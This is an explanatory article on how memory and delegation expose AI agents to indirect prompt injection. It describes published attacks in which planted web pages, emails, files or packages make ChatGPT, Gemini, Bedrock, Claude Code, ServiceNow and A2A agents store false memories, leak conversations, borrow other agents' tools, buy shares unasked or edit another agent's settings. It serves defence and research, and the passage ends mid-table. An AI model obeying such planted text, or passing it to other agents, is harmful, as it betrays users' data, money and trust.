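# Security risks of AI agents that store memories and delegate tasks to other agents

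## How agents remember and delegate, and where untrusted text gets in

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it search the web, read a mailbox, edit files or send a payment. Many agents now also keep notes from one session to the next, and many hand parts of a job to other agents. Memory and delegation make agents more useful on long tasks, but they also give outsiders new ways to attack. Someone who plants a sentence in a web page or an email may get an agent to store it and act on it weeks later, or may get one agent to read it and another to act on it. Nearly all of the risk comes from how text moves through these systems.

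### The loop and the single stream

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies tools, permissions, memory and any further agents. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The harness builds a prompt around the user's request and sends it to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user, and one user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

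A model's context is everything it has available when it produces its next output. Context length is limited, and long jobs reach the limit. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness compacts it, replacing the long history with something shorter. In an early version, the replacement was just a summary that the model wrote.

A typical context therefore mixes the developer's instructions, the user's request and material returned by tools, which may include web pages, emails or other people's files. Codex labels each item in the initial prompt with a role, which Bolin lists in decreasing order of weight as system, developer, user and assistant. A server then combines the labelled items into one prompt and converts it into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model works on. The labels can influence the model's output but don't guarantee anything about it. David C writes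 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that nothing in a current model enforces a separation between the instructions in its prompt and the data.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping commands and data apart, so that the database can never run the data. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) reports a widely held view that separating instructions from data will solve prompt injection in the same way, leaving only ordinary security work.

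David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because a database engine handles commands differently from data, while a language model uses all of its input to predict the next token. Developers can train a model to favour real instructions over look-alikes in the data, mark the data as data, or scan for attacks. He grants that some of these defences make attacks harder but doubts that any of them is a cure. He argues from how current models are built and reports no measurements, so his argument doesn't establish how much harder attacks can become. Tallam objects to the comparison because even a complete cure for injection would not settle what each agent is allowed to do, a question that becomes pressing once agents delegate.

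### Instructions that arrive as data

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first, the worry was that users would type instructions to override the developer's. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full description of another danger, which they named indirect prompt injection. An attacker with no access to the application hides instructions in material that the application will later read, and the model follows them. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in a CV. When the recruiter's system reads the CV to score the application, the model treats the hidden text as an instruction to approve the candidate.

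Greshake and colleagues showed that such attacks worked against Bing's chat assistant, which ran on GPT-4, as well as code-completion tools and test applications they had built. For instance, the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser responded to web page text that was invisible to human visitors. The attacks could also arrive through emails, code repositories and snippets that users copy from an attacker's site. These demonstrations established that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they succeeded.

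They also anticipated the risks of memory and of communication between agents. They wrote that an attack could persist across sessions if the injection was saved to memory, and noted that ChatGPT's plugins could already save a conversation along with the documents retrieved in it. An injection could also spread if an email assistant that reads and sends mail passed it on, or if the model in one application wrote it into a memory that other applications share.

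### What an agent keeps, and how it comes back

When a session ends, its context goes. Long-term memory is whatever text the harness keeps after that and can put into the context of later sessions. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, define a memory system by three parts: a store, a write function that turns context into an update of the store, and a retrieval function that takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a test environment for attacks on memory, write the same idea as a cycle. Before session $t$ the harness retrieves

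$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the user's request, $M_{t-1}$ is the store as the previous session left it, and $\rho$ is the retrieval method. The harness joins $c_t$ to the request and the agent sets to work. After the session the store becomes

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t),$$

where $\tau_t$ is the record of the session and $U$ stands for everything the memory system does when it writes, such as extracting facts, linking them or merging them with older ones. The record includes the tool results. So an email that the agent read is part of $\tau_t$, and whatever survives $U$ can come back in $c_{t+1}$ or in any later session, right beside the user's own words.

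Harnesses differ in what triggers a memory write, which can be an explicit instruction, a standing policy, compaction, or a finished task that looks worth turning into a routine. Dash and colleagues report that typically nothing checks the content before it is stored, and that current systems keep no robust record of where an entry came from (its provenance).

They sort the contents of the store into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the surroundings, such as a preference or a company policy. Experience memory holds records of past tasks and how they turned out, so that the agent can repeat what worked. Procedural memory holds reusable sets of steps, which the agent loads and follows when it gets a matching task. Dash and colleagues regard procedures as the most valuable target because they directly control what the agent does. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*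 (2025), a survey, also includes factual and experiential memory, but its third category is working memory, the workspace for a single task, which is closer to what this field calls context. The kinds also overlap in practice, since a stored "fact" that the user always wants something done is effectively an instruction.

Anthropic describes two kinds of memory in its coding agent, Claude Code. The user writes instruction files, and the agent writes notes for itself about the user's role and preferences, corrections, project decisions and where to look things up. Note-taking is on by default in sessions on the user's own machine. The notes are plain text files that anyone with access to the machine can read, and they stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. Both the instructions and the notes enter the context as text that guides the model without binding it, and Anthropic tells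 users who want to block an action outright to use a separate mechanism. Any note, including a planted one, therefore acts as a strong suggestion to the model.

An agent can retrieve stored text in several ways. The simplest is to load it at the start of every conversation. Claude Code does this with an index of its notes, loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first.

Most research systems search by similarity instead, according to *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey; another, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), likewise treats this as the standard baseline. An embedding model turns each stored entry and the current request into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The harness then ranks the entries by the cosine of the angle between the request $q$ and the entry $m$:

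$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) describes the two usual cut-offs. An entry must reach a minimum score, and only the top few that do go into the context. Some systems also use other factors. For example, Generative Agents, an influential simulation in which agents plan their own days, adds how recent a memory is and how important a model judged it to be.

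A harness can also let a language model choose which memories to retrieve. In one design, the model analyses the new task and writes a detailed query for the memory store. In another, MemGPT, the model is given the levels of memory as tools and picks which one to search and how. Claude Code works somewhat like this with its detailed notes, which stay on disk until the model opens one. A model can pick up distinctions that a similarity score misses, but this costs more when it requires an extra model call.

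How an agent retrieves memories affects whether an attacker's planted text returns. If the agent always loads the memory file, the text returns every time, provided it falls within the length limit. If the agent uses similarity search, the text returns only when a later task resembles it, so the attacker does best with a subject that comes up often. If a model chooses which memories to load, the outcome depends on what that model judges relevant, which is harder for an outsider to predict.

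### Handing work to other agents

Delegation spreads one job over several contexts. An agent called the orchestrator divides up the task and writes a brief for each part. A sub-agent takes the brief, reads sources, uses tools and sends back a report. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* sets out exactly what crosses the boundary in the company's own software. Normally a sub-agent starts with a fresh conversation, along with its own standing instructions, its tools and the project's instruction file. The brief is the only content that the orchestrator passes down. Everything the sub-agent reads on the way stays in the sub-agent's context, and only its final message returns, which the orchestrator may then summarise once more for the user. (There is an exception, the fork, which copies the whole conversation so far.)

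Anthropic recommends using sub-agents for side tasks that would otherwise flood the main conversation with search results and logs. This separation also has a security benefit, because a sub-agent that only reads documents doesn't need tools to change them. But the orchestrator gets a conclusion without the material behind it. If the sub-agent's report states that a supplier's bank details have changed, the orchestrator can't tell from that sentence whether the information came from a signed contract or a stranger's email. The origin of untrusted text is lost when a trusted agent, tool or summary passes it on, an effect that could fairly be called *laundering*.

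The severity of this risk depends partly on who owns the agents. Inside one harness, a single owner sets the permissions and can in principle inspect every message. Agents may also deal with each other as peers owned by different parties, as when one company's purchasing agent writes to another company's sales agent. Nobody then controls both agents, so the recipient must check who sent a message as well as whether its content is sound. Agents that never exchange messages can still affect one another through shared files or memory. In Claude Code, for example, all working copies of a code repository on the same machine share one directory of notes, so a note from a session in one copy can appear in a session in another.

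Each handover also raises questions about what agents and users are authorized to do. In Tallam's example, an orchestrator sends two agents to fetch data from separate datasets and has a third combine the results for the user. Even if planted text could not fool any of these agents, someone would still have to decide whether the third agent may see both results, whether the user may see the combination, and whether an agent that accepts a task acts with the sender's authority, its own, or neither. Limiting the permissions of delegated agents is a field of its own.

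### The confused deputy

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the problem with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its home directory because it kept statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

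The compiler used its own permission to overwrite that file on behalf of a user who had none. Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters" and has no way to keep their authority separate. His solution was the capability, a single reference that both names a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output, which users could do only for files they were allowed to write to.

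That works because a compiler is a fixed program. Its programmer can find the line that writes statistics and the line that writes debugging output, and attach the right permission to each. An agent has no such lines, because its next action depends on all the text in its context at once. Dash and colleagues note that a model cannot reliably determine which source a given piece of that text came from. This is what David C means when he calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He concludes that designers should limit what a confused model can do, and that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

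### One email, followed through both channels

Yang and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent handles email and billing. An email arrives that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices also sent to a certain address, which belongs to the attacker.

An agent without memory reads the email during some task, and the text enters its context. If the agent follows the instructions in it, one invoice may leak. The context is lost when the session ends, so the attacker would have to get the email in front of the agent again to repeat the attack.

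If the agent has memory, the write function receives the session's record and may save the email's instruction as the user's preference for handling invoices, where it looks like any other stored preference. The next month, when the user asks the agent to send a customer an invoice, the retrieval function finds the entry because it concerns invoices, and the agent sends a copy to the attacker. It can do the same for every later invoice. Deleting the email doesn't stop this, because the agent is now working from the stored entry.

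Now suppose the work is delegated, with one sub-agent reading the mailbox and another issuing and paying invoices. The orchestrator asks the first for any billing instructions. The first reports the false preference in its own matter-of-fact wording, and the orchestrator includes it in the brief for the second. The second agent never receives the email, so it can't check it, however good it might be at recognising suspicious emails. If the orchestrator also stores the report in memory, the stored preference no longer identifies the email as its source, because that link was lost in the report.

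David C cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The agent without memory has the stranger's email in its context, so it should not be able to send invoices while the email is there. In the other two cases, the agent that acts has only a stored preference or another agent's report. A harness that didn't record where that text came from would have no basis for lowering the agent's privileges.

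The false preference causes harm only if it gets into the store, comes back in a relevant session, and then changes what the agent does. Researchers measure these steps under various names, the plainest being *write rate*, *recall rate* and *use rate*. If each later rate counts only the cases that passed the step before, the chance of harm in a given later session is roughly the product of the three, so it can be low even when no single step is secure. Repeated sessions raise the chance of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that an entry already in the store has a one-in-ten chance of changing the agent's behaviour in any given session. If sessions are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in twenty sessions is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88 per cent. They may well not be independent, since an entry that fits one invoice probably fits the next.

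OWASP (2025), an organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has an entry for each channel in its 2026 Top 10 for Agentic Applications: ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning, and ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication. ASI07 fits the invoice example less well than its title suggests. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as covering unauthenticated or unprotected messages that allow spoofing, but the mailbox sub-agent's report would pass any authentication because the sub-agent did send it.

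Unless otherwise stated, "the attacker" from here on means someone who controls outside content, such as a web page, a document, an email or the output of a tool, but not the model, the memory store or the user's messages. Dash and colleagues assume a similar attacker, who cannot read the store or observe the agent's reasoning, does not know which model is running, and works from public documentation. Yang and colleagues let the attacker insert text once, into a single tool result, and do nothing more while the agent carries on with ordinary tasks. Anyone who can send an email has these powers. Some earlier experiments gave the attacker direct access to the memory store, so their success rates do not measure the risk from a stranger's email. Yang and colleagues also run a stronger version of their own attack, in which an optimiser refines the planted text using a description of the memory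 system.

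## What has been demonstrated against products and seen in use

The false invoice preference was an invented example, but researchers have made real products behave in much the same way. Since 2024 they have planted text in the memories of ChatGPT, Gemini, an Amazon-hosted agent and Claude Code, and have used one agent to gain access to another's capabilities. Two further reports describe attempts outside research, by companies trying to write themselves into assistants' memories and by criminals tampering with the files that coding agents load.

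In most of the demonstrations, a researcher attacks their own account or test system, tells the vendor, and then publishes. Most of the researchers work for firms that sell security products, and nobody has much reason to publish a failed attack, so we can't tell from the published cases how often such attacks work.

### Documents that write to memory

ChatGPT has a memory tool that saves facts about the user for later chats. In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that text on a website could make the model save false memories. OpenAI closed the report, classing it as a model safety issue and not a security concern. A month later Rehberger sent a fuller demonstration, which he described that September in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, on his blog Embrace The Red. The user only had to open a web page or document containing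 the attacker's text with ChatGPT's Mac app. The text made the model store an instruction that caused ChatGPT to send the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker's server in every later chat.

The data leaked through image loading. ChatGPT can display images from the web, and to fetch one, the app sends a request to the server that holds it. If the model adds the user's words to the image's address, the server's owner receives them. OpenAI learned of this leak in April 2023 and added a check on addresses that December, but only to the web version. The Mac app still had the leak when it came out the next year. Memory made the leak much worse, because one visit to a malicious page now affected every later conversation.

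OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, so an attacker could no longer read the user's chats this way. But Embrace The Red warned that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store whatever an attacker wanted, which could include false information about the user. The demonstration was also fragile, since Rehberger's original text stopped working in July 2024 and he had to find another version for his video.

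Google's Gemini generally doesn't call sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while it is processing untrusted material. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (Embrace The Red, 2025) describes how Rehberger got round this by adding a delay. He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Hidden text in the document made Gemini add an instruction to the summary to save certain facts about the user if their next reply was an ordinary one, such as a yes. The summary ended with a question. When Rehberger answered it, Gemini treated the save as his request and stored an invented nickname, age and set of opinions. When asked his age, Gemini gave the invented one.

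Here the instruction is laundered within a single conversation. It began in a stranger's document, passed into Gemini's summary, and took effect on the user's next turn, when the defence no longer applied. A rule that depends on what the model is currently reading will miss an instruction it read one turn earlier.

Rehberger reported the problem in December 2024, more than a year after he had reported the underlying trick. Google rated its likelihood and impact as low and left open whether the product team would fix it. The rating has some justification, because the user has to open a hostile document and then continue the conversation, and Gemini displays a notice whenever it saves a memory. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual user could still be significant, and that hidden instructions would become harder to spot as models produce longer answers.

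By 2025 OpenAI had added barriers around ChatGPT's memory too. According to *ZombieAgent*, from the security company Radware, a chat could not use memory once it had used connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. ChatGPT also would not open an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory. Radware researcher Zvika Babo found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connector.

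Babo's attack needed the user to share one file. Text in the file made ChatGPT store two rules in its memory. The first was to look up a particular email from the attacker before answering any message and follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. Because the first rule pointed to instructions in the mailbox, an attacker could presumably change those instructions later by sending another email, without altering the memory again. In a separate test, Babo altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice.

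Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for others. Three days later it sent an improved version, for which it claimed a 100 per cent success rate without giving the number of attempts. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack the next day, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Tenable's *HackedGPT* also lists persistence among seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT.

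Radware also demonstrated a way for the attack to spread. A hostile email contained instructions for ChatGPT to collect addresses from the user's inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same message to each address. Each further spread depended on that server, whereas in the worms researchers have built in the lab, the agents pass the text on themselves.

### A summary that carries the attack

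ChatGPT and Gemini save a memory when the model calls a tool, and the user may notice. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, a model instead summarises each session when it ends, if the developer has turned memory on. The harness then puts the summaries into the agent's system instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep the summaries for up to 365 days.

In October 2025, Royce Lu and Jay Chen of Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack on an agent's memory summary in *When AI Remembers Too Much*. They built a travel assistant that could book and cancel trips and read websites. The attacker had no access to the assistant and needed only a web page and a way to persuade the user to give the assistant the page's address. The page displayed a guide to American national parks, with instructions hidden below it.

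The hidden instructions were meant for the summariser, which receives the full conversation, including any web pages the agent fetched, between markers for its start and end. The page contained fake copies of these markers, which made part of its text appear to be outside the conversation, where the summariser's own instructions are. During the chat, the assistant just answered the travel question about parks. When the session ended, the summary included the attacker's instructions under an invented topic heading.

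The user came back several days later to book a trip. The assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server, using the same tool it used to read websites. Nothing in either conversation would have looked wrong to the user.

Lu and Chen used Amazon's default templates and its Nova Premier model, but did not turn on Bedrock Guardrails, an optional set of filters. They say the attack reveals only the general problem of prompt injection, not a vulnerability in the platform itself. Amazon told them that Guardrails gives effective protection when set to look for prompt attacks. Unit 42 accepts this and also recommends a default check on user input, but reports no test with either one switched on. The input check is less convincing because it examines what the user typed, which here was a harmless question and a web address.

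The travel assistant kept each user's memory separate, so one poisoned page could affect only one person. That separation isn't automatic everywhere. In April 2026 Ori Hadad of Unit 42 published a study of AgentCore, another Amazon platform for building and running agents. According to SecureW2's summary, *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, the starter toolkit creates permissions so broad that any agent in an account can read and poison the memory of every other agent there. An attacker who took over even the least important agent could therefore reach all the others. Amazon responded that these automatically created permissions "should never be used in a production system".

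### A package that rewrites an agent's notes

Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco attacked Claude Code by a more conventional route. They hid the attack in a package for npm, the standard JavaScript package manager, which lets a package run a script when someone installs it. When the user asks Claude Code to set up a code repository, Claude Code offers to install the packages the repository needs. If the user agrees, the script runs with the user's own permissions.

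Habler and Chang's attack on Claude Code overwrote the memory notes of every project on the machine. It also changed a global setting so that a command ran before each prompt and added its output to the context, and it edited the user's command-line settings to turn automatic memory back on if the user had disabled it. Habler and Chang first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a fixed phrase, and Claude Code did so each time. They then planted bad security advice. When they asked where to keep an API key, a secret that gives a program access to a service, Claude Code recommended writing it into a source file that everyone with access to the code could read. It advised against the safer methods and gave no warning.

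In the Claude Code demonstration, the script wrote the notes directly to the memory files, so no model had to be fooled into storing them. The demonstration shows the effects of poisoned notes, but it did not test how often a web page or email could get Claude Code to write such notes itself. The script had the user's permissions and could also have done a lot of damage without touching the memory. Changing the memory spread bad advice to every project, disguised by the assistant's usual tone, and the advice would have continued after the user deleted the package.

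Anthropic's reply to Cisco relied on the same fact about permissions. The company regards the user of the machine as fully trusted, along with any script that runs as that user, and holds users responsible for checking the packages they install. It still changed Claude Code, which from version 2.1.50 no longer puts user memories into the system prompt, the developer's instructions to which a model gives the most weight. Cisco says this "significantly reduces" the problem, but does not report repeating its tests on the new version or mention any change to the setting that ran a command before each prompt. A planted note should now carry less authority, but Claude Code's notes still enter the context, so the change gives no reason to expect a planted note to reappear less often.

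Habler has since made the broader claim that a poisoned memory can spread to other users and to sub-agents, in Help Net Security's April 2026 interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*. He calls the finding MemoryTrap, a name also used in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, an article by one of the researchers. Cisco's report demonstrates persistence across one user's sessions and projects. The Claude Code test did not include spread to other people or agents, though this is plausible where they share memory.

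### One agent borrowing another's powers

Companies use ServiceNow's software to manage support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can discover one another and pass on tasks they can't complete alone. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed how someone not involved in a task could exploit this.

Costello set up a user account that could create tickets but not read other people's. He then created a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that might read it. An administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent could only read and summarise, but the planted instructions told it to look for an agent that could do more. ServiceNow's orchestrator found one with permission to read and edit records, and this second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker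 could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to make the attacker's account an administrator and to email data out of the company.

By default, Now Assist agents act with the privileges of whoever started the task, in this case the administrator. This makes the attack a confused deputy problem, like Hardy's compiler, except that two agents share the deputy's role. The first agent read the hostile text but lacked the tools to act on it. The second agent had those tools and received what looked like a routine request from the first. An administrator who reviewed only the first agent might reasonably have judged it harmless.

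ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The company told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to make this clearer. Costello also called it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" (The Hacker News, 2025). The defaults put agents published to the same channel on one team and make them discoverable to each other. The attack also needs tools that run without a person's approval, and Costello's main advice is to require approval for any tool that can edit records or send email. He chose which of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to combine, so his tests don't show how many customers have a setup that would fail in the same way. AppOmni sells a product for monitoring these agents.

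Agents inside one company's ServiceNow system have a common owner, but the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard, lets agents from different organisations exchange tasks. In October 2025, Unit 42 described an attack on such exchanges that it named agent session smuggling. The attacker controls an entire agent and can adapt to each reply, which makes them more capable than an attacker who can only plant text.

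Unit 42 built both a user's financial assistant and the hostile agent that the assistant delegated research questions to. When the user asked for news about the AI market, the research agent asked the assistant a series of innocent-looking questions before delivering its answer. The assistant's replies revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In a second test, which assumed that the attacker already knew what tools the assistant had, the research agent induced the assistant to buy ten shares the user had not asked for. In both tests the user received the news summary as normal, and the exchange between the agents appeared only in a display for developers.

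The researchers found no flaw in A2A itself and said they had not observed the attack in the wild. Their financial assistant was a test agent that could buy shares without approval, which a real one shouldn't be able to do. They recommend that a person approve such actions through a separate channel that the model can't influence. They also recommend signed credentials for agents, but concede that these don't help when a trusted agent has been compromised.

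The last of these demonstrations needed only shared files, with no messages between the agents. Many developers use two coding agents on the same code, for instance to get a second opinion. Rehberger had earlier shown that hostile text could make a coding agent rewrite its own security settings, and vendors responded by blocking such changes. In September 2025, his post *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* on Embrace The Red showed that one agent could still rewrite another's settings. Willison (2025), in a note on the post with the same title, wrote that running several agents reopens the exploit.

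In the demonstration, planted text takes over GitHub Copilot, a coding agent owned by Microsoft, and makes it edit Claude Code's settings files. The next time the developer starts Claude Code, it loads the altered settings and runs the attacker's code. As an optional further step, Rehberger notes that Claude Code could then loosen Copilot's settings. Microsoft did not consider the problem severe enough for an immediate fix, but said it might look into improving its protections.

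Like a poisoned memory, a tampered settings file is dangerous because it outlasts the session and the agent loads it automatically. Blocking an agent from editing its own settings doesn't protect them if another agent can edit them.

The disagreement in these cases was over whose job it was to prevent the attack, and no vendor said that the attack didn't work. Amazon and ServiceNow pointed to how customers configure their agents, and Anthropic pointed to what users install. Where vendors did change a product, the first step of the attack could still work. OpenAI's 2024 fix, for example, blocked one route by which a planted memory could leak data, but a stranger could still plant the memory.

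### Companies that ask to be remembered

Microsoft (2026) provides the best evidence of memory poisoning in ordinary use, in this case by marketers. Many websites now have a button that summarises the page with AI. The button is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the prompt included a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or favour it in future conversations. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning.

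Unlike in every attack described so far, the text reaches the model as the user's own request. Microsoft lists separating the user's instructions from outside content among the protections in its Copilot assistant, but such a defence would miss this text unless it also treated pre-filled prompts as outside content. The attacker defined earlier controls a web page or an email but not the user's messages, whereas a company with one of these buttons can write one of those messages if the user clicks it.

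Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind ("over 50" in the post's introduction). The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software, marketing and recipe sites. All of them contained wording intended to make the effect last. Some were written to store whole passages of marketing copy, with product features and selling points. One promoted a web domain easily confused with a well-known site, and another came from a company that sells security products.

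The motive was commercial in every case, and according to Microsoft the companies were all real businesses, not hackers or scammers. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools such as CiteMET, a ready-made code package for adding these buttons, which its promoters present as search-engine optimisation for language models. Website plugins are also available. A marketing department can adopt the technique without knowing anything about security, and may well see it as an extension of its work on search rankings. The technique is objectionable because visitors who ask for a summary also get a lasting change to their assistant that they did not agree to.

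It is much less clear whether the attempts worked. In Microsoft's demonstration with a made-up website, an assistant's saved memories end up listing the site as a trusted source, so the write step can succeed. Microsoft gives no success rate for the 50 real prompts, and says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It adds that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot. The harms in the post are hypothetical, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a forgotten click. Microsoft follows this story with "This isn't a thought experiment", but it observed only the attempts, not a purchase like this one.

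One way to see how far the count is from a measure of harm is to write out what harm would require. The number of later answers that these links distort would be roughly

$$N = D \times k \times w \times s \times r \times u,$$

where $D$ is the number of links that reach people, $k$ the share that they click, $w$ the write rate, $s$ the number of later sessions per user, $r$ the recall rate and $u$ the use rate. Microsoft's 50 is none of these. It is the number of different prompts, each of which might have reached one inbox or a million, and the post gives no figure for deliveries, clicks, stored memories or altered recommendations.

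The number of attempts is also uncertain. A count based on email traffic misses any website button whose link nobody emailed, so the true number of companies is probably higher. The searches that Microsoft suggests to its customers look for links with words such as "remember" and "trusted" in the prompt. If its researchers searched in a similar way, they would have found only prompts with such wording, which would explain why every prompt they found had it. Microsoft concludes that the technique is "already widespread". Finding thirty-one companies in two months is decent evidence that marketers in many industries are trying it, but weak evidence of how many assistants now hold their entries.

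### Tampered files in a criminal campaign

In May 2026 criminals used an attack that resembles Cisco's demonstration. Researchers at the security company Socket identified the campaign, which used malicious packages posing as developer tools and security scanners, and named it TrapDoor. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) reports more than 34 packages and over 384 versions and artifacts across npm and the equivalent registries for Python and Rust. The attackers targeted developers working on cryptocurrency and AI to steal cryptocurrency wallets and login credentials.

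The packages also planted altered versions of CLAUDE.md, the file that Claude Code reads for instructions, and its counterpart for Cursor, another AI coding tool. Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* reports that the attackers hid the added instructions in invisible characters, which a model receives but a person looking at the file wouldn't see. It dates the earliest package to 19 May and says that the attackers also proposed code changes to well-known AI projects, including LangChain, a toolkit for building agents.

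TrapDoor shows that criminals, as well as researchers, now try to plant instructions where agents will load them. It also somewhat weakens Anthropic's position that users must check what they install, because the packages were designed to look like useful tools, some of them security tools. It is weaker evidence that the planted instructions worked. The packages also contained their own program for stealing credentials, so they may have stolen developers' passwords without any agent following the instructions.

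### How far this evidence goes

One successful demonstration refutes the claim that a product is safe from this kind of attack, but it applies only to one version with one set of settings, and these change quickly. Rehberger's first attack text for ChatGPT stopped working within weeks, Unit 42's travel assistant had its filters turned off, and Anthropic changed Claude Code after hearing from Cisco. A fix is also weak evidence that the next version is safe, as Radware found by reversing the sequence of steps that OpenAI had blocked. Success rates have to come from controlled experiments, in which researchers repeat an attack many times and also count the failures.

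In the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and many of them joined in. Reports of the incident don't give text planted by an outside attacker as the cause, so it isn't evidence about planted text.

Harm from a poisoned memory would also be hard to recognise. In a November feature, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, O'Flaherty (2026) quotes David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the technology company Conscia, who points out that an assistant may act on a planted fact weeks later, "in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with". Someone who gets a biased recommendation in March has little reason to connect it with a button they clicked in February. Few victims would come forward whether the technique worked well or hardly at all, so a shortage of reported victims is poor evidence of how well it works.

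The companies that run the assistants are better placed to find out. They could count how many stored memories came from a pre-filled link and test how often those memories change later answers. Microsoft runs Copilot and knew what to look for, but its study includes neither figure.

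## Experiments on planting a false memory

The first experiments on poisoned memory gave the attacker substantial help. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues attacked agents through their memories and knowledge bases. Dash and colleagues point out that this attack required direct access to the stored data.

MINJA, an attack that Dong, Xu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, needed only ordinary queries to plant a false memory. The attacker is a user of the agent, which keeps records of the attacker's queries. If several people share one memory, the agent can retrieve those records when someone else asks a related question. Dong and colleagues reported that over 95 per cent of their injections reached the store and over 70 per cent of their attacks succeeded. But a user can talk to the agent directly and try again after a failure, while an attacker who sends an email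 usually gets one attempt and sees no reply.

Studies from 2026 test that weaker attacker. They report attack success rates from under 1 per cent to over 90 per cent, and differences between the studies explain much of that spread.

### Four routes into the store

Dash and colleagues describe four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The channels differ in what triggers a write and what determines its content.

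In an explicit write, the agent stores what a piece of text instructs it to remember. Rehberger's attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini worked this way. Other writes follow from a standing policy, when the system prompt instructs the agent to save whatever seems relevant or important. Any incoming text can then trigger a write, and the model judges what qualifies. An attacker can therefore plant a memory with a statement that looks worth saving, without issuing a command.

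Compaction writes to memory when the context fills up or the session ends, as with Unit 42's travel assistant. The model selects what seems important, usually with no instruction to treat outside material differently. Outside text uses up context, so whoever writes it has some influence over when compaction happens.

The last channel is the routines that an agent saves from experience. An agent that completes an unfamiliar task may save the steps as a routine, including any hostile step it carried out. Some agents also revise their routines after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as validated, so later versions can come to depend on the hostile step.

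To compare attacks on these channels, Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench and ran it on two open-source personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same model (GPT-OSS-120B) and default settings. MPBench contains 3,240 attack cases, 600 for each of five kinds of attack and 240 for a sixth that applies only to Hermes, because OpenClaw doesn't turn experience into procedures. In each case, the agent gets a routine task, such as handling an email or a file, and the material for the task contains the planted text. After the session, another model compares the memory store with what the attacker wanted stored. The agent then gets a related request in a new session, and the researchers check whether the planted entry shows in the response.

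Dash and colleagues call this last measure retrieval success. It counts a stored entry only if the entry changes what the agent does, so it combines the recall rate and the use rate.

| Planted text | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later influence if stored | Hermes: stored | Hermes: later influence if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
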